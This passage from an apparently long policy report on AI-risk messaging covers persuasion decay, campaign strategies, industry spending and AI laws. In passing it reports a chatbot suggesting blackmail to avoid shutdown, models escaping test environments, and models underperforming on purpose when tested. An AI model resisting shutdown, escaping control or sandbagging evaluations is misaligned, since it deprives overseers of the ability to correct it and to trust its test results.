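
The later figures for human persuaders and for the chatbot on social media are too small to distinguish from zero.

A simple way to describe such fading is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of its size in every week. Suppose, as an invented example, that a video raises support for AI regulation by 10 points and that 3 points are left after four weeks. If the effect after *t* weeks is 10 × e^(−kt), then:

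3 = 10 × e^(−4k), so k = ln(10/3) / 4 ≈ 0.30 per week

half-life = ln 2 / k ≈ 2.3 weeks.

The effect therefore halves about every 2.3 weeks. After eight weeks, 0.9 points would remain, and after twelve weeks, 0.3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Real effects follow this curve only roughly. In the social media pilot, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in the first three weeks. At that rate it should have reached about 0.03 after nine weeks, and it did, although several readings in between were higher than the curve predicts. Other effects drop quickly and then level off. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that the effect of newspaper opinion pieces fell by about half in ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. If it had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have been left after a month. A small part of an effect may also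 last much longer than the rest, since 1.9 points remained ten months after a conversation with an AI.

Two of the experiments on messages about AI itself tested whether the effects lasted. In the field experiment with online workers, the effects of the comments were still present after four to seven days. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy.

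That follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect. If the groups kept their relative sizes, the margin of error on the difference between the pessimistic and control groups was nearly five points. The original 6.7-point effect therefore probably did not last in full, but two or three points of it might have. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the surveys and may have made people forget a short political statement.

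The experiment in *Science Communication*, the one by Brodeur and colleagues and the three by Hoes and Gilardi measured only immediate effects. None of the experiments on AI messages followed people for a year, so they cannot show that a message produced a lasting shift.

### One exposure and weeks of coverage

Experiments can overstate a message's effect outside a survey because they make people pay attention. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, whereas people who see the same statement on a phone can scroll past it.

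Even if readers gave a viral post their full attention, the national effect would be modest. If the introduction's hypothetical post, read by 30 million American adults, moved them as much as the pessimistic statement did, it would win over about 2 million people, or three-quarters of a percent of the adult population.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, especially when they answer the same questions just before and just after reading. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with this design, which included "Doomsday" articles to check whether a single reading session can shift answers at all. Margalit and Raviv reduced this risk by sending their final survey from an apparently unrelated employer.

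Most of the experiments presented only one side of the argument, as did Michael Horowitz's earlier experiment on autonomous weapons, but outside a survey people soon hear the other side. The balanced statement about jobs comes closest to a debate. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement.

But testing a single exposure can also understate the effect of weeks of coverage. In the invented example, an effect loses about 26% of its size each week. If every week's news added another 2 points, the total would climb towards 7.7 points and stay there until the coverage stopped, then fade at the same rate. Steady coverage of AI since 2023 could therefore have kept concern high in Pew's surveys even if no single story had a lasting effect.

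The calculation assumes that the tenth story persuades as well as the first, which is unlikely but hard to test properly. Researchers who ran the MSNBC experiment calculated that they would need more than 12,000 participants to detect the added effect of a second dose of partisan news, even if it worked as well as the first.

Even an experiment that large would miss any cascade that the coverage started.

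Several of these experiments took place in 2024, by which time nearly everyone in them had probably heard some warning about AI. The control groups had therefore seen only one warning fewer than the treated groups. If the earliest warnings have the most influence, as the answers of the newcomers at Harvard weakly suggest, the 2024 experiments would underestimate the effect of the same messages on the public in the spring of 2023.

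## What follows for governance strategy

The effect of a single message usually fades within weeks, while a law can take years to pass. People who want rules for AI have tried to get around this by preparing bills in advance, campaigning steadily on harms that already worry the public, or creating viral moments of their own. Critics of technology panic want lawmakers to ignore the latest scare.

### Have a bill ready

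Advocates who favor preparing early accept John Kingdon's view that attention moves on before anyone can draft a law. They write the bill and find sponsors first, then wait for politicians to become receptive. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI as a state legislator, thought politicians were receptive in September 2026. A week after Jacob Coxon's post, he said, "Even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs" (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*).

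Low salience hinders this strategy less than the others, because sponsors can refine a bill for years while few voters pay attention. Gold reports that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for Bores's new organisation, AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about. Yet a legislator who takes up such a bill runs little risk with voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

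Waiting for an event to prompt legislation is dangerous, though, if that event is the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill and could still prevent later spills, but no later law could undo a permanent loss of control over AI. People who favor preparing bills in advance can reply that the trigger need not be a disaster, since a resignation post was enough to get senators talking about new laws. A finished bill can also pass without a trigger.

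Having a bill ready is not enough if the people in power have a different proposal ready, because opponents can use the same opening. The White House had already proposed a national framework that would override state laws limiting AI development. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that three weeks after the post, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

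### Campaign on jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms that people can imagine happening to them. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American participants saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well and varied least, and those about extinction came last.

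This method ranks messages against each other but does not show how many people any of them would move, so the top-ranked theme could still persuade almost nobody to contact a legislator. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be a more useful campaign subject than jobs, despite scoring lower.

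The strategy assumes that rules against everyday harms would also help with larger dangers. Anger over a teenager's suicide might lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also be useful if a model could escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues take environmentalism as their precedent, since it combined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one lasting cause.

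But legislators could also set an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that campaigners must present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The suit shows that concern for children can lead to legal action, but it relies on consumer protection law, which offers little help against a model that breaks out of its test environment.

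The online essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* makes a more modest case for drawing more public attention to job loss and surveillance. It argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. Hostile voters can encourage a city council to block a data centre or an attorney general to investigate a company. Even where these efforts fail, companies may spend more on safety because they expect trouble.

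The essay's author admits that hostility can backfire, for example if fear of China leads Congress to speed up AI development. One reader objected that uninformed attacks on AI, mostly over art, had driven people to a forum that favours faster progress. The author thought this risk was small because the forum had only about 13,000 members.

### Create the moment

Some campaigners support media work themselves rather than wait for an outsider such as Coxon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for about a dozen experienced online creators. Its fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

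Paying established creators increases reach. The British non-profit ControlAI's own videos received just over 8,000 views in total on its channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another channel received 1.6 million. An episode of the science series *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million views, though that is still equal to less than 1% of American adults.

*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, was a larger attempt of the same kind. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but that figure doesn't measure how many people saw the film or what they thought of it. Researchers could learn what viewers thought by questioning them before and after the film, as Andrew Balmford's team did with *The Day After Tomorrow*.

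The main objection to this strategy is that nobody can plan a viral moment. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that earlier warnings didn't catch on because the public was not yet receptive. By September 2026, incidents with escaped models and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had changed that, but Coxon did not foresee the reaction to his post.

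Campaigners can answer that more attempts give them better odds. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 30 projects had a 2% chance of reaching a mass audience, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds would be:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

If Lambert is right, however, the attempts are not independent. All are likely to fail while the public is uninterested, and several may succeed once it is receptive. It would then be better to spend the money when interest is already rising.

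Chasing views also tempts creators to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who profits from anxiety about AI, complains that popular accounts of the experiment left out the fact that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's legitimate options.

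Secret payments could do more damage. On 5 September, three days before Coxon's post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying group had offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the group would not name its funder and had scripted everything down to how frightened she should look. She refused the offer. Viewers who learn that some warnings are paid performances may doubt the sincere ones too.

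### The industry's money and messages

The other side also pays creators. Build American AI, a group with links to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, offered $5,000 for each optimistic post, according to Huxiu. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers whom a marketing firm had probably paid to share articles, most of which favoured the industry. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Model Republic inferred the payments from tracking codes in the links, and the firm declined to comment.

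Coxon's post also set off a wave of criticism of people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". All nine spiked right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, but others had no known ties.

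Johnston is a critic of the industry and chose accounts because they were spreading these arguments, so the data can't show how much of the backlash was coordinated. The data do show that a viral moment mobilises opponents as well as supporters. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told the Inquirer that the money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers saw AI safety as something to either embrace or oppose.

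The industry's largest investment was in elections, through super PACs. These American groups can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman and technology investors. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees.

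Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Bores's campaign for Congress. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The November results looked bad for the industry. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races that news organisations called. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

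These results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Republicans did badly in general, and about $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). AI groups had also put only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general election races by late October, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

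### What 25,000 videos were about

People scrolling through TikTok or YouTube seldom see the arguments these campaigns pay for. Free Systems' *Memes &gt; Doom* analysed about 25,000 videos about AI from 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total, using language models to sort them by attitude and topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one.

| Videos that embrace AI | Share (%) | Videos that resist AI | Share (%) |
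|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43 | Theft of creative work | 22 |
| Careers and productivity | 25 | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19 |
| Creative tools | 15 | Job losses | 13 |
| Education | 8 | General dislike of AI | 13 |
| AI companions | 4 | Extinction | 8 |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1 | Energy and data centres | 6 |

Free Systems weighted these topics by views. Extinction's 8% share is small for a subject that dominates arguments among experts and campaigners. Many of the popular videos on it were clips of well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of what they had said. Data centres had an even smaller share, although opposition to them won dozens of local votes that year, so viewing figures are evidently a poor guide to what people will vote on.

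A reader of the study pointed out that views do not measure agreement. The researchers classified videos by the creator's attitude, so a video with 2 million views can count as embracing AI even if its comments are full of complaints about "AI slop". The ratio may reflect how cheaply people can make videos with AI more than how much viewers like them.

Another reader doubted that memes belonged in the positive group, since someone can make a dancing panda with AI and still want strict rules. If the table's shares also held for the number of videos, leaving out memes and effects would cut the ratio from 3:1 to about 1.7:1.

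### Keep alarm out of rule-making

Critics of technology panic think campaigns like these lead to bad laws. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has written about "technopanics" since the early 2010s. He wants governments to allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear, using existing law where possible. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, traces much of the alarm about human extinction to organisations funded by a few wealthy donors.

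In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects in particular to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He is less worried by people who sincerely fear extinction. He respects them, though he thinks they are wrong. He argues that fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged, held back reactors and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He wants governments to restrict harmful uses of AI, and he supports federal pre-emption so that one state cannot hold back development everywhere.

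Ng's criticism applies to campaigners who fear extinction but talk about jobs because that message tests better. They can reply that job losses and harm to children are real concerns, and that every political movement chooses which of its arguments to put first. The nuclear comparison is weaker than Ng suggests, because American reactor orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, and energy prices also affected support.

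In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar complaint about the companies themselves. He accuses them of "doom trolling", which means publicising terrible dangers from products they continue to build. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames but that it can't stop making them while less careful carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop and try to make their competitors stop too, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people for money.

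A company could believe its warnings and still think that quitting would only leave the field to more reckless competitors. Newport considers this an excuse. One of his readers brought up the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which hid what they knew about the risks of their products. Companies that followed Newport's advice to behave like ordinary consumer businesses might similarly say less about dangers that only they can see. His argument also does not cover Coxon, who left his company and gave up his shares.

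Shielding lawmakers from alarm favors industry, which keeps lobbying when the public looks away. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that get little public attention. If the danger is real, calm may produce rules that are too weak. Defenders of this strategy can answer that they want better procedures rather than silence. Kuran and Sunstein, for example, recommended cost-benefit analysis and scientific peer review as checks on scares.

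### Most of the laws came before the post

| Date | Measure | Timing relative to Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | 11 months before |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | about 9 months before |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for access to new models | about 3 months before |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | about 2 months before |
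| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order | 3 weeks after |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain proposes an international compact | 12 weeks after |

The three state laws require large developers of advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois was the first state to add annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). All three governors signed before the September post. The Illinois governor signed in the same summer that the models escaped and AI employees released their open letter, but the legislature had already passed the bill.

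California's AI law, SB 53, owes more to persistent sponsors than to any viral moment. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting. Wiener put both into SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought her state's RAISE Act closer to California's law, giving later states a model to copy.

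The 2023 warnings may have helped start this process, since Wiener introduced SB 1047 about eight months after the extinction statement. But SB 53 became law 28 months after the statement, when few Americans ranked AI among their top issues. This counts against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that policymakers will not act against entrenched interests unless the issue is salient to the public. Their claim may still hold for stricter rules, because the bill that most of the industry fought hardest did not become law.

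The June order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

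New capabilities probably mattered more here than public opinion. According to Huxiu, Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and it had opened its Mythos model to only a dozen organisations. The warning also spread on TikTok, so a smaller viral moment may have added to the pressure.

The federal response after Coxon's post was milder. The order of 29 September replaced the official term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In early October, after meeting the heads of AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had dismissed Coxon's warning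 as a "doom loop", to set up incident reporting.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026). Burnham said he proposed it because AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which Coxon also feared. The post may have made the proposal more attractive, but the proposal was not yet a law or treaty.

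### Writing laws for uncertain support

Nobody can know whether the concern of autumn 2026 will last or prove justified. Legislators can write laws that allow for both uncertainties.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This guards against overreaction, but the law may lapse if attention fades. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause also does not guarantee that legislators will reconsider the law calmly. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with expiry dates on several surveillance powers, and made most of those powers permanent in 2006.

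The effect of an expiry date also depends on whether it applies to the law or to the approvals granted under it. Under the EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified crops, each approval lapses after at most ten years but the law does not, so companies have to seek renewal. The same arrangement for AI would keep the rules in force after public attention fades, but it would not address overreaction.

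A review clause requires officials to reassess a law at set intervals while it stays in force. California's technology department, for example, must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Such reviews offer some protection against both problems, though legislators can ignore the recommendations.

Incident-reporting duties mainly guard against fading attention, because companies must keep reporting after journalists lose interest. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Reports can also limit overreaction if they include how often a system was used, as crash rates per mile do for driverless cars. Without usage figures, a list of frightening incidents could cause the next scare. Reporting also depends on companies being candid, and Cruise was not candid about its robotaxi.

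A law can make action depend on a set threshold instead of public attention. It might, for instance, require an outside audit once a model passes a specified hacking test. The audit would then happen even if nobody was paying attention, and a viral post alone could not trigger it. Legislators still have to choose the right thing to measure. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. Tests of ability have a different weakness, since a model may deliberately underperform when it detects a test.

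An independent agency can also protect against both problems, because its staff keep working when attention fades and can decline to act on a scare with little evidence behind it. How well this works depends on the agency's powers and on who controls its budget and appointments. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Tempe crash thoroughly but could only recommend changes. The European Food Safety Authority assessed the science on modified crops, but EU governments could ban crops it considered safe. An AI agency with the power to act on its own findings would be harder to ignore, but the companies it regulates would have more reason to try to influence it.
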